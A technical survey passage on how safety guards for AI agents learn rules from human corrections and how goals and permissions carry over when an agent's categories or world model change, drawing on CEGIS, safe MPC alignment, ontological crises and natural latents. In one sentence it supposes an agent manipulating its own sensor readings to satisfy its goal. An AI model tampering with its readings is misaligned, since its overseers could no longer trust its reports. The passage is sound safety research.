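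A guard can also keep refining forever, like the tool that adds constants. If it responds to each override by exempting one file, it will exempt Monday's build log, then Tuesday's, and never form a rule that covers all build logs. Leaving individual file names out of its vocabulary would force it to generalise, as leaving out the constant 1 does for Blast. But Blast then checks $x=y$ against every step of the program, and the guard can't check "all build logs are safe" that way.

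### How many corrections one rule can need

Suppose the guard's rule is that a file is safe to delete if it is at least $t$ days old, where $t$ is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The guard proposes a value for $t$, and a person responds with a file that the rule misclassifies, if there is one. People can't answer this kind of question, called an equivalence query, reliably, but assuming they can makes the corrections easy to count.

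A guard that starts at 1,024 and lowers $t$ only as far as each override requires may need 1,023 overrides, one for each day. A guard that always proposes the middle of the remaining range needs at most ten corrections, because each correction eliminates at least half of the candidates. For example, if the guard proposes 512 and the person overrides a block on a 300-day-old file, $t$ is at most 300. If the person instead objects to the deletion of a 700-day-old file, $t$ is more than 700.

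The fast guard may allow as many as ten unsafe deletions, while the slow guard never allows any because it only lowers $t$ to an age that the person has approved. The fast guard can avoid unsafe deletions by asking about a file of the middle age before touching it, which also takes ten answers.

The *Littlestone dimension* extends this count to any set of rules. An opponent chooses a case, waits for the learner to predict the verdict, and then announces the opposite verdict. The opponent may continue as long as some rule in the set fits every verdict so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force the best possible learner to make. Equivalently, it is the depth $d$ of the deepest complete tree in which each node is a case, the two branches are the verdicts, and each of the $2^d$ paths fits some rule in the set. With $N$ possible thresholds, it is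 $\log_2 N$, rounded down.

If the learner may propose rules from outside the set, the dimension is also the number of counterexamples that the best learner using equivalence queries needs in the worst case. For the earlier problem of finding the one file in 1,024 that must be kept, the dimension is 1, because the only possible counterexample to the guess "no file must be kept" is the file itself. Angluin's learner could need 1,023 queries only because every guess had to name a file.

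If $t$ can be any real number, the dimension is infinite. There is always another threshold between any two candidates, so the opponent never runs out of cases. But each correction still halves the remaining interval. Starting from a range of 1,024 days, 21 corrections are enough to find $t$ to within a minute. A fixed number of corrections can therefore approximate $t$ very closely even when the dimension is infinite, though no fixed number is enough to find it exactly.

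A helpful person would need far fewer cases than an opponent. The *teaching dimension* of a set of rules is the number of labelled cases a teacher needs to rule out every alternative to the rule that is hardest to teach. For the age threshold it is 2, because the oldest file that must stay and the youngest that can go are enough to identify the threshold. Jha and Seshia show that for a finite set of rules, the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples CEGIS needs. A lucky guess can need fewer if the oracle confirms it, but a guard can't count on a person for that confirmation, so it can be certain only by ruling out the alternatives.

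For some sets of rules, neither a clever learner nor a helpful teacher makes any difference. If a rule can decide each of eight combinations of features separately, as in the signed contract example, both dimensions are 8.

CEGIS always ends if the set of rules is finite, but it may not if there are infinitely many candidates. For the infinite case, Jha and Seshia compare the kinds of counterexample an oracle could return. They show that *minimal* counterexamples, the smallest in some fixed order, have exactly the same power as arbitrary ones, whether or not the learner's memory is limited. So asking users for the simplest example of a mistake won't make an endless loop end, though it may make their corrections easier to interpret.

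Another kind of oracle returns only counterexamples that are no larger than the positive examples the learner has seen. With unlimited memory, this makes the learner strictly weaker, since the counterexample it needs may be too large for the oracle to return. With limited memory, the learner can no longer find some programs but can find others that it could not find with arbitrary counterexamples, presumably because the size limit gives it some information about examples it has forgotten.

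A guard with limited memory can also cycle between the same rules, like the repair loops Boetius and Leue describe. If it remembers only its latest correction, it may allow PDFs after a person overrides its block on an old manual, block them after a complaint about a contract, and allow them again after the next override on a manual. All of Jha and Seshia's results assume the oracle's answers are correct, so they don't cover a person who makes mistakes.

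### Cutting down the possible constraints

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, calculate in advance how many corrections a robot can need. Their robot uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which means that it plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first action and plans again. It knows its task but not what the person considers safe. It assumes that a planned motion $\xi$ is safe if

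$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0$$

The features $\phi_0,\dots,\phi_r$ are fixed, and the robot has to learn the $r$ weights $\theta$. It begins with a box that contains every value of $\theta$ it considers possible.

The person corrects the robot by indicating a direction, such as "up" or "left". The robot ignores the size of the correction, because people tend to push too far. To interpret the direction, Xie and colleagues combine the cost of the task, $J$, with a penalty that grows without limit as the motion approaches the edge of the safe region:

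$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\gamma\ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. The robot plans by minimising $B$ with its current guess for $\theta$. Xie and colleagues assume that the person's correction $a$ would, on average, reduce $B$ if the robot used the person's own weights $\theta_H$, or at least not increase it:

$$\langle a,\nabla B(\xi,\theta_H)\rangle\le 0$$

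They also assume that people step in while the plan is still inside the region they consider safe, since a correction can't help after a car has crashed. Both conditions can be written as linear inequalities in the weights, so each correction cuts the set of possible weights along flat boundaries and removes those that violate either inequality.

One of these cuts always passes through the robot's current guess. The plan minimises $B$ for that guess, so the gradient there is zero and the inequality holds with equality. If the guess is near the middle of the remaining set, the cut has to remove a large part of it, whichever direction the person chose. Xie and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set, and they state that each correction then leaves at most this share of the volume:

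$$\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_i)}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_{i-1})}\le 1-\frac1r$$

Here $\Theta_i$ is the set that remains after $i$ corrections. This is the guard that guesses the middle age, extended to $r$ dimensions.

An infinite set of weights would normally allow an endless series of corrections, so the method needs some tolerance. Suppose the weights that would satisfy the person include a ball of radius $\rho$. Its volume is $\tau_r\rho^r$, where $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions. Corrections that meet the assumptions never cut into this ball, so the remaining volume can't fall below the ball's. But after $i$ corrections it is at most $(1-1/r)^i\,\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $i$ gives the limit:

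$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\rho^r/\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

With two weights, a box of side 10 has area 100 and a ball of radius 0.5 is a disc of area 0.785. The formula gives $\ln(0.00785)/\ln(0.5)\approx 6.99$, so $K=7$. With eight weights, the box has volume $10^8$ and the ball about 0.0159, and the formula gives $K=169$. $K$ is larger because the ball is a far smaller part of the box, and each correction is only guaranteed to remove at least an eighth of what remains.

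The stated share is slightly too optimistic for two weights. If the remaining set is a triangle, the ellipsoid's centre is the triangle's centre of mass, and a cut through that point parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area instead of half. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that a cut through the centre of mass leaves at most $1-(r/(r+1))^r$ of the volume. Using the centre of mass for every guess would raise the first limit from 7 to 9 but reduce the second from 169 to 46. Xie and colleagues decided against it because the centre of mass is very hard to compute exactly.

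In simulation, the method needed far fewer corrections than the limit allows. For an obstacle course with five weights, it took 25 to 30 corrections, while the formula gives 69. For a pendulum with two weights, it took an average of 11.8, compared with 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction. (The paper puts the limit for the pendulum at 17.28, apparently because the calculation leaves out a factor of π. The formula gives 16.)

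### Declaring that no constraint fits

The limit also provides a test for failure. If the person is still correcting the robot after $K$ corrections, some assumption must be false. The box may contain no ball of acceptable weights that large, or some corrections may have pointed the wrong way.

Xie and colleagues can detect one cause more specifically. They prove that if all the acceptable weights lie outside the box, the remaining set shrinks towards the box's boundary. The cuts never remove acceptable weights, so if a point well inside the box also survived every cut, everything between that point and a ball of acceptable weights outside would survive too. Part of this region would lie inside the box and have positive volume, which is impossible because the remaining volume tends to zero.

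This proof describes what happens after infinitely many corrections. In practice, the robot checks after $K-1$ corrections whether its guess is very close to the boundary. If so, it stops and reports that its set probably contains no suitable constraint. In a simulated test with a box that excluded the true weights, the guess moved steadily towards the boundary and the method stopped after seven corrections.

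The boundary check finds weights that are outside their allowed range. If the robot lacks a feature, there may be no acceptable weights anywhere. The proof then doesn't apply, and the remaining set could shrink to a point in the middle of the box. Exceeding $K$ would still show that something was wrong.

Xie and colleagues suggest choosing features by trial and error, starting with a few and adding more until the person is satisfied. Combined with the limit on corrections, this resembles Jhala and McMillan's chain of languages. The robot could use two features until it reaches the limit for two, then move to four, then eight. For the box of side 10, the limits are 7, 37 and 169, so the worst case is 213 corrections, compared with 169 if the robot starts with eight features. If two features are enough, it needs at most seven.

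### What happened with real users

Fifteen people from Arizona State University tested the method in two simulations. They used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a narrow gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the person gave up. People succeeded in 89.3 per cent of trials in both tasks, and their successful trials took an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. The same people then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving, with a limit of 15 corrections. They succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials, and the successful trials took an average of 6.9 corrections.

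Most failures came from people's mistakes. In one drone trial, the person started with a mistaken "up" correction and never managed to fix the flight. A wrong correction can permanently remove the right weights, because the method discards candidates and never restores them. Xie and colleagues propose adding slack to the inequality or filtering out suspicious corrections, but they tested neither.

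The theory also explains less of the successes than it seems to. The drone's constraint had 20 weights, so each correction was guaranteed to remove only at least a twentieth of the remaining volume, and 16 corrections could have left 44 per cent of it. People stopped correcting the drone because it reached its targets, which were all higher than the gate. The learned boundary matched only the gate's top edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate, since nobody had a reason to correct it near the bottom edge.

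### Supervisors who disagree and standards that change

All these limits assume that the corrections follow one fixed standard. Xie and colleagues mention a restaurant robot that passes within a foot or two of the tables, which suits some diners and makes others uncomfortable. Their method allows some variation, as long as one ball of weights is consistent with everybody's corrections. Otherwise, the cuts may eventually remove every candidate.

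A guard that splits cells has no such natural end. Suppose Ana and Ben each review a random half of the file agent's proposals and disagree about 10 per cent of them. Any rule gives each disputed file a single verdict, and whoever disagrees with that verdict will review the file half the time. They will therefore keep correcting at least 5 per cent of proposals, however finely the guard splits its cells. If the guard treats every pair of opposite verdicts as proof that a cell is too coarse, it will keep searching for a property of the files that explains the dispute. With enough irrelevant features it will find one, but the next dispute will contradict it.

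Recording who gave each verdict lets refinement handle the dispute as an ordinary split, with one rule for Ana and another for Ben. Someone still has to decide whose rule applies to which files, and more corrections from Ana and Ben won't settle that.

People can also contradict their own earlier verdicts. Suppose the guard has learned that files are safe to delete after 30 days, and a new policy raises this to 60. A method that only discards candidates ruled out 60 when the person first approved deleting a 45-day-old file, and it cannot restore that candidate. Forgetting old verdicts would let the guard follow the change, but only if the guard learns faster than the policy changes. In the worst case, a guard with eight weights needs 169 corrections, which take about 34 weeks at five a week. If the policy changed twice a year, that guard would never finish learning one version before the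 next took effect.

The record of verdicts often shows why refinement does not end. If one person gives opposite verdicts on apparently identical files in the same week, the guard probably lacks a feature. If the conflicts disappear when each reviewer's verdicts are logged separately, the reviewers disagree with each other. Conflicts only between old and recent verdicts suggest that the person's standard has changed, and showing them an old case again is a quick way to check.

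### Choosing when to stop

A fixed budget is the only rule that always works, in the sense that it always stops the loop. Vinzent and colleagues gave each policy 12 hours, Xie and colleagues allowed 25 corrections in their simulations, and AUTOSPEC has a limit on iterations. AUTOSPEC also stops when no edit improves its score. Other loops could stop when a counterexample comes back, as it did in SLAM, or when the corrections exceed a calculated limit. These rules behave very differently on the problems above:

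| Stop when | Program with $x$ and $y$ | Ana and Ben | What the stop establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget runs out | Stops | Stops | Nothing about the cause |
| The score stops improving | May never stop, since every round removes a false alarm | Stops at around 5 per cent corrections | No available edit helps on the scored cases |
| A counterexample comes back | Never stops, since every path is new | Stops once both have judged the same file differently | The last change failed, or the verdicts conflict |
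| Corrections reach $K$ | Doesn't apply, since the set of predicates has no limit | Stops after at most $K$ | An assumption is false |

A score plateau is probably the most useful signal for everyday false alarms, but it is a poor one for rare hazards, which barely affect the score. The limit $K$ provides much better evidence of failure, though it requires a rule with a fixed number of weights, and a few mistaken corrections can make a suitable set of rules appear unsuitable.

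A verifier can stop without a proof, but a guard must still handle the next file. It can block every cell where verdicts conflict and refer those files to a person, which adds no missed hazards. If the agent proposes 40 deletions a day and a tenth fall in such cells, someone has to decide about four files a day indefinitely.

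## What happens to goals and permissions when categories change

When a guard changes its categories, it also changes the terms people have used to instruct the agent. Suppose the file-tidying agent has permission to delete "old project files", a goal that assigns a value to each category of deletion, and learned estimates of how often people object in each category. All three refer to the categories, so if the categories change, someone has to decide what the permission now covers and which values apply.

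### Splitting cells and redrawing them

Let $h$ be the old abstraction and $h'$ the new one. The change is a *refinement* if every new cell lies inside a single old cell. There is then a function $q$ that sends each new cell to the old cell it came from, and for every case $c$

$$h(c)=q(h'(c))$$

Any rule over the old cells then also applies to the new ones. If $G$ was the guard's rule, applying $q$ and then $G$ gives every case the same decision as before. The permission to delete old project files covers exactly the new cells that $q$ maps to "old project files". This works after any number of splits, because the functions can be applied one after another.

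A *revision* redraws the categories so that some old cell is no longer a union of new ones, and then no such $q$ exists. Suppose the guard sorts 200 files by folder, and the agent may delete project files but not personal ones. The company then abolishes folders, and the guard starts to sort files into drafts and final versions:

| | Were project files | Were personal files |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 60 | 20 |
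| Final versions | 40 | 80 |

The old permission has no exact equivalent in the new categories. Allowing the agent to delete drafts would expose 20 personal files to deletion, and blocking drafts would stop it from deleting 60 files that it was previously allowed to delete. A cautious designer could allow a new category only if it lies entirely inside categories that were allowed before. This rule adds no missed hazards, but here it blocks all 200 files.

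Merging cells is the simplest kind of revision. Mergers like those in Ji and Filieri's method preserve the safety label the cells share, but would destroy any other instruction that treated the cells differently.

### What the parts of a split inherit

After a split, the old instructions can still be applied, but they may no longer be right for each part. That depends on what the old statement claimed about the cell:

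| Statement about the old cell | What follows for its parts |
|---|---|
| Every case is safe | Every case in each part is safe |
| Some case is unsafe | At least one part contains an unsafe case |
| The cases are worth +0.4 on average | The parts' averages, weighted by size, come to +0.4 |

Permissions usually carry over well when a cell is split. If a guard blocked the cell because of one dangerous file, it can block both parts without adding risk and unblock the harmless part later. If it allowed a cell in which every case really was safe, it can allow both parts.

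Averages cause more trouble when a cell is split. Suppose 90 per cent of the deletions in a cell are worth +1 and 10 per cent are worth −5, while doing nothing is worth 0. The average is $0.9\times 1-0.1\times 5=+0.4$, so the agent carries out all of them. If a split then separates the two groups perfectly but both parts inherit +0.4, the agent still prefers the harmful deletions to doing nothing. With the correct values it would skip them, which would raise the average from 0.4 to 0.9.

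The old value can't supply the correct ones. With $a$ for the value of the larger part and $b$ for the smaller, it implies only that

$$0.9a+0.1b=0.4$$

The correct values $a=1$ and $b=-5$ satisfy this equation, but so do $a=0$ and $b=4$, which would make the harmful deletions the only ones worth doing. Further evidence has to come from outside the old goal. For example, if a person values the harmful cases at −5, the equation gives $a=1$.

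Inherited values can make the agent more dangerous than it was before the split. Suppose the effort penalty is 0.1 for a harmful deletion and 0.2 for a harmless one. If both parts inherit a value of +0.4, the agent calculates a net value of 0.3 for harmful deletions and 0.2 for harmless ones. When it has time for only some of them, it does the harmful ones first. Before the split, it couldn't tell them apart, so only about one deletion in ten was harmful.

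Learned estimates are also averages. ProbGuard's count for its robot turning on the stove is 31 out of 184. If the category were split by whether the robot is alone in the kitchen, that count might divide into 30 out of 100 when it is alone and 1 out of 84 when it is not. The monitor could recount from its logs only if they recorded whether anyone else was there.

An average can also become wrong while the categories stay the same. If a share $p$ of the deletions is harmful, the cell's average value is $1-6p$, which is negative when $p$ exceeds one sixth.

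### Translating a goal between two models

An agent may also replace its entire *ontology*, the set of categories in which it represents the world and its goals. Its goal refers to states of the old model, so the goal may be undefined in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, it can no longer evaluate that goal.

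A goal defined in terms of sensor readings would keep its meaning when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate its own readings. The alternative is to translate the goal into the terms of the new model.

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action $x$, the model moves between states with probabilities given by a matrix $T^x$, and each state produces observations with probabilities given by a matrix $A$. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. A map $\phi$ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average of the old goal $U$ over that distribution.

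In the folder example, the counts in the table serve as the map. A draft was a project file with probability 0.75 and a personal file with probability 0.25. If deleting a project file is worth +1 and deleting a personal file is worth −5, averaging gives deleting a draft a value of $0.75(1) + 0.25(-5) = -0.5$.

An agent with a new model of the world usually has no such counts, so de Blanc chooses $\phi$ by comparing how the two models behave. A second map, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes from old states to new ones. The method picks the pair that minimises

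$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. The first term is small if the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The second term tests the same thing in the other direction, and the last two compare the predicted observations. (The formula printed in the paper has extra factors in the last two terms that don't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

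In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. This is a revision, because the new middle position doesn't belong to any single old position.

De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points and kept the best result. This result matched the two new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It mapped the new middle position to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The translated goal gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

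This case is easy because the agent can see the ends. If its goal had been to stand in the old second position, the same map would give the new second position a value of 1 and the middle about 0.5, and it isn't obvious that the middle should have any value. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original. That is true of the ends, but by the paper's figures the middle position maps back to itself only 28 per cent of the time.

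De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires both models to have the same actions and observations. The map depends only on how the states behave, which matters for safety. If two old states have the same transitions and observations, swapping them leaves the score unchanged. For the file agent, a contract with no other copy and one with ten copies could be such a pair. If the goal treats them differently, the method can't determine which new state corresponds to which old one.

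### Finding carbon atoms in a new physics

De Blanc's method starts with two models whose states are specified in advance. It is harder to find what a goal refers to in a model the agent has built itself. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The goal looks precise, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of or how the agent's model represents it.

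*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes how an agent's goal could fail when its categories change. Programmers train the agent on outcomes labelled by how much diamond they contain, using a tool that finds atoms in the agent's model. The agent then develops a nuclear model, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms in the new model, so every outcome there gets the same score. If the agent gives this model a probability of 99.9999 per cent, its choices depend entirely on the other models, which share the remaining one-in-a-million probability.

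The Arbital entry takes this further with an agent that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. The simplest explanation for the results of quantum experiments, to such an agent, is a giant computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer.

A permission can fail in a similar way even if the agent never discovers new physics. Suppose a guard allows every deletion except those in the "Contracts" folder. If the company stops using folders, the exception matches nothing, and the guard allows every deletion. A guard that blocks every deletion except those in a "Temporary" folder would instead block them all. That is a nuisance someone will soon report, but the first failure may go unnoticed until the agent deletes a contract.

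A person would say that carbon atoms are "really" nuclei with six protons and carry on. Yudkowsky calls this *utility rebinding* and points out that it can involve a value judgement even if the change is a pure split. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two more neutrons. Applying the old goal through $q$ would count both as carbon, but the programmers never considered whether they wanted diamonds made of carbon-14. The entry compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make people matter to us.

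The agent could ask the programmers, but it would have to identify them in its new model too. Similarly, the file agent might have an instruction to ask a file's owner when in doubt. If the company moves all its files to shared team accounts, the agent no longer knows whom to ask.

A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that the problem comes from the diamond example, which tempts people to write the goal directly in terms of a particular model. A real agent would have to learn what a programmer is from its observations, and the same process could identify programmers again under a new physical theory. Soares considers a similar approach, in which the system reinterprets its original training data whenever it gets a better model. He thinks this is promising but that making it precise will take new ideas.

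The idea is easier to apply to a guard, because a person's verdict $v(c)$ is about a particular case, not a cell, and so remains valid under any set of categories. After a revision, the guard can assign each reviewed case to its new cell and relearn its rule. This requires a record with enough detail to compute the new features. The guard can't check whether a file it deleted last month contained a signature if that wasn't recorded. There may also be too few verdicts to cover the new cells. With 12 reviewed cases and 20 new cells, at least eight cells have no verdict.

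### Features that stop going together

Relearning a rule from old verdicts doesn't always give a single answer. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *model splintering* for cases where a concept that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a better one. *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution that captures which features tend to occur together.

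In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent learns to sort smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs. Rewarding it for red objects or for smooth objects gives the same result in training, and the two rewards differ only when a furry red cube turns up. New features don't always make the possible rewards diverge. If the agent learns to distinguish several shades of red, and every cube still has one of them, all the natural ways of extending the reward agree.

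The rule for protecting the signed contract was ambiguous in the same way, since it could be based on file type, owner or name. Armstrong suggests that an agent should become more cautious or ask for feedback when natural extensions of its goal conflict.

Refining in stages can hide the disagreement. Suppose every file that people protected was both signed and in the "Legal" folder, and every file they allowed to be deleted was neither. The guard records only folders, so it learns to block deletions in "Legal". Later it adds a feature for signatures. The old rule, applied through $q$, still blocks all deletions in "Legal" and allows the deletion of a signed lease in "Sales". The original verdicts support "block signed files" equally well, but the guard can't detect this if it checks only its previous rule. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original training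 environment, which for a guard means returning to the original verdicts after every split.

More feedback helps only if the person has a settled view. Armstrong distinguishes missing information about what people want from wants that are undefined. "Honour", for instance, once seemed to be a single thing, but people now distinguish reputation, integrity, chastity and more. An instruction from ancient Greece to increase people's honour wouldn't tell an agent which of these to pursue. Similarly, a user who told the file agent to "keep originals" may never have thought about electronically signed contracts, where every copy is identical. If so, they would have to decide what they want when the agent asks about one.

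Some category changes are much harder to handle than others. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong contrasts a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, with extreme changes of ontology, where it is really unclear what to do. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) connects the problem to debates in the philosophy of science, including the one about incommensurability, the idea that two theories may have no common terms into which both can be translated.

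### Concepts that survive a change of model

Some concepts may carry over to almost any accurate model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this is guaranteed. A *latent* is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a die. Take two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent $\Lambda$. The latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

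$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition, *mediation*, means that once you know $\Lambda$, neither observation gives you any further information about the other. The second, *redundancy*, means you can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone. The bias of a die nearly meets both conditions if $X_1$ is the first 500 rolls and $X_2$ is the next 500. Either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, and the batches are independent once you know the bias.

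Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. Bob's latent must contain everything the two observations have in common. If Alice's latent can be computed from either observation alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, the guarantee must hold both when Bob's latent is $X_1$ itself and when it is $X_2$, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from each observation alone.

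The theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side she noted, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

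If "carbon" is a natural latent, an agent that switches to a nuclear-physics model of the world still has the information it needs to find carbon, but the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Even a perfect translation of "carbon" wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 is worth having.

Some distinctions that matter to a guard may also fail the conditions for a natural latent. Whether a contract has another copy can't be worked out from either half of the file, so it isn't a natural latent over the file's contents. It could be one over the backup log and the archive's index, if each shows whether a copy exists and they have nothing else in common.

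The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is strict, and close predictions may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post by the same researchers, describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other possibility a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so roughly 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view. By that measure their predictions are close for a channel of this size, but the first agent's natural latent contains all million bits and the second agent's is empty.

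One commenter replies that small updates should sometimes change a model drastically, as when a single clever experiment decides between two theories of the brain. This seems true of learning, but it doesn't help anyone whose instructions to the agent relied on the old theory.

The researchers have partial repairs. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows, roughly, that a latent that is natural under every weighting of the possibilities is also natural under each possibility separately. Another repair builds latents by resampling, or drawing new values at random from the model's own probabilities. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed in October 2025 that an earlier theorem about resampling was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proves a replacement that uses a different measure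 of error.

*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a more basic objection, that useful abstractions depend on the observer. An agent that only has to free up disk space can predict everything it needs from file sizes, so it has no reason to form the concept of an only copy, however important that concept is to the file's owner.

### Which of these problems splitting avoids

A loop that only splits cells avoids the worst of these problems, provided it keeps measuring the old features:

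| Problem | If the loop only splits | If it merges cells or replaces features |
|---|---|---|
| An old permission has no exact equivalent | Doesn't arise | Arises whenever a new cell mixes allowed and blocked cases |
| A rule matches nothing | Doesn't arise | Arises when the feature it uses disappears |
| The values of the parts are unknown | Arises | Arises, and even the old average may be impossible to carry over |
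| The old verdicts support several rules | Arises | Arises, and the record may lack the details needed to notice |

If an operator installs a newer model to convert LiSA's reported cases into numbers, the groups of similar cases can change all at once. This is easy to overlook because nobody has edited a rule.

A designer can often turn a revision into a refinement by keeping the old features alongside the new ones. In the folder example, this gives four cells: project drafts, personal drafts, final project files and final personal files. The permission to delete project files then covers exactly two of them. Keeping both sets of features increases the number of cells, and 50 old categories combined with 50 new ones could produce 2,500. The designer can merge some cells again after checking that no goal, permission or estimate depends on the difference between them.

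This works only for files that have a value for the old feature. A draft written after the company abolished folders was never in a project or personal folder, so a person has to decide whether the old permission covers it.

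## Updating categories in a running agent

Even a clean split can do damage if it takes effect partway through a task. Suppose the file-tidying agent has permission to move 100 old project files to a new archive. For each one, it copies the file to the archive, redirects everyone's links to the copy, and deletes the original. It has finished 60 files, and has copied file 61 and redirected its links, when someone complains about a deletion in an unrelated task. The guard then splits "deleting an old project file" by whether the file is digitally signed, and blocks the deletion of signed files. File 61 is a signed contract, so the agent is no longer allowed to delete the original.

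Finishing the move would be unsafe because the archive's file format drops digital signatures, and the original is the only signed version. If the agent stops where it is, people who follow the links will find an unsigned copy and may conclude that nobody signed the contract. Undoing the move means deleting the copy, along with any comments a colleague may already have added to it.

The agent can get out of this safely by pointing the links back at the original, keeping both files and asking someone. But a guard that only allows or blocks deletions can't find this option, since neither the old rule nor the new one mentions links.

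### Waiting for a quiet moment

Software engineers have a similar problem when they replace part of a system that has to keep running. *The evolving philosophers problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) treats such a system as a set of components that carry out transactions with one another. A component is *quiescent* if it is not taking part in a transaction and will not start one, and if no other component has started or will start one that needs it. An engineer can then replace it without interrupting a transaction.

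To make the target component quiescent, the engineer tells it to become *passive*, along with every component that can start a transaction requiring it, directly or through others. A passive component starts no new transactions of its own but still serves those of others. The target will then become quiescent in finite time, provided that every transaction finishes in finite time. The engineer only needs to know how the components are connected, because Kramer and Magee separate the system's structure from what its components are computing.

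The file agent's three steps for each file could count as one transaction. A guard that waits for quiescence would keep the agent from starting file 62 but let it finish file 61 under the old rule, and so delete the contract.

Waiting for quiescence keeps a transaction from mixing old and new rules, but it also lets transactions already under way finish under the old rule. That is reasonable when a company replaces its folders with a new filing system, or when the new rule allows something the old one blocked, but it is a poor choice when the guard is changing because the old rule was dangerous.

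### Stating what must hold during the change

A more flexible approach is to specify what the system may do while it switches from the old rules to the new ones. *Assured and correct dynamic update of controllers* (Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, 2016) does this for *controllers*, automata that choose a system's actions in response to events. A synthesis tool computes a controller from a model of the environment and a specification, so the controller meets the specification by construction. For an update, the tool also needs a *transition requirement* $\Theta$, a formula that restricts when and how the change may happen.

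Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, summarise the method before applying it to drones. Let $G$ be the old rule and $G'$ the new one. The event *hotSwap* puts the new controller in place. That controller then decides when to stop guaranteeing the old rule (*stopOld*), when to switch over the software and sensors (*reconfig*), and when to start guaranteeing the new rule (*startNew*). It must satisfy $\Theta$ and three other conditions:

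$$G\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{stopOld}$$

$$\Box(\text{startNew}\Rightarrow\Box G')$$

$$\Box\big(\text{hotSwap}\Rightarrow(\Diamond\text{stopOld}\land\Diamond\text{reconfig}\land\Diamond\text{startNew})\big)$$

Here $\Box$ means "always", $\Diamond$ means "eventually", and $\mathbf{W}$ means "holds until". So the old rule holds until the controller declares it over, the new rule holds from its declared start, and the controller must eventually make the change.

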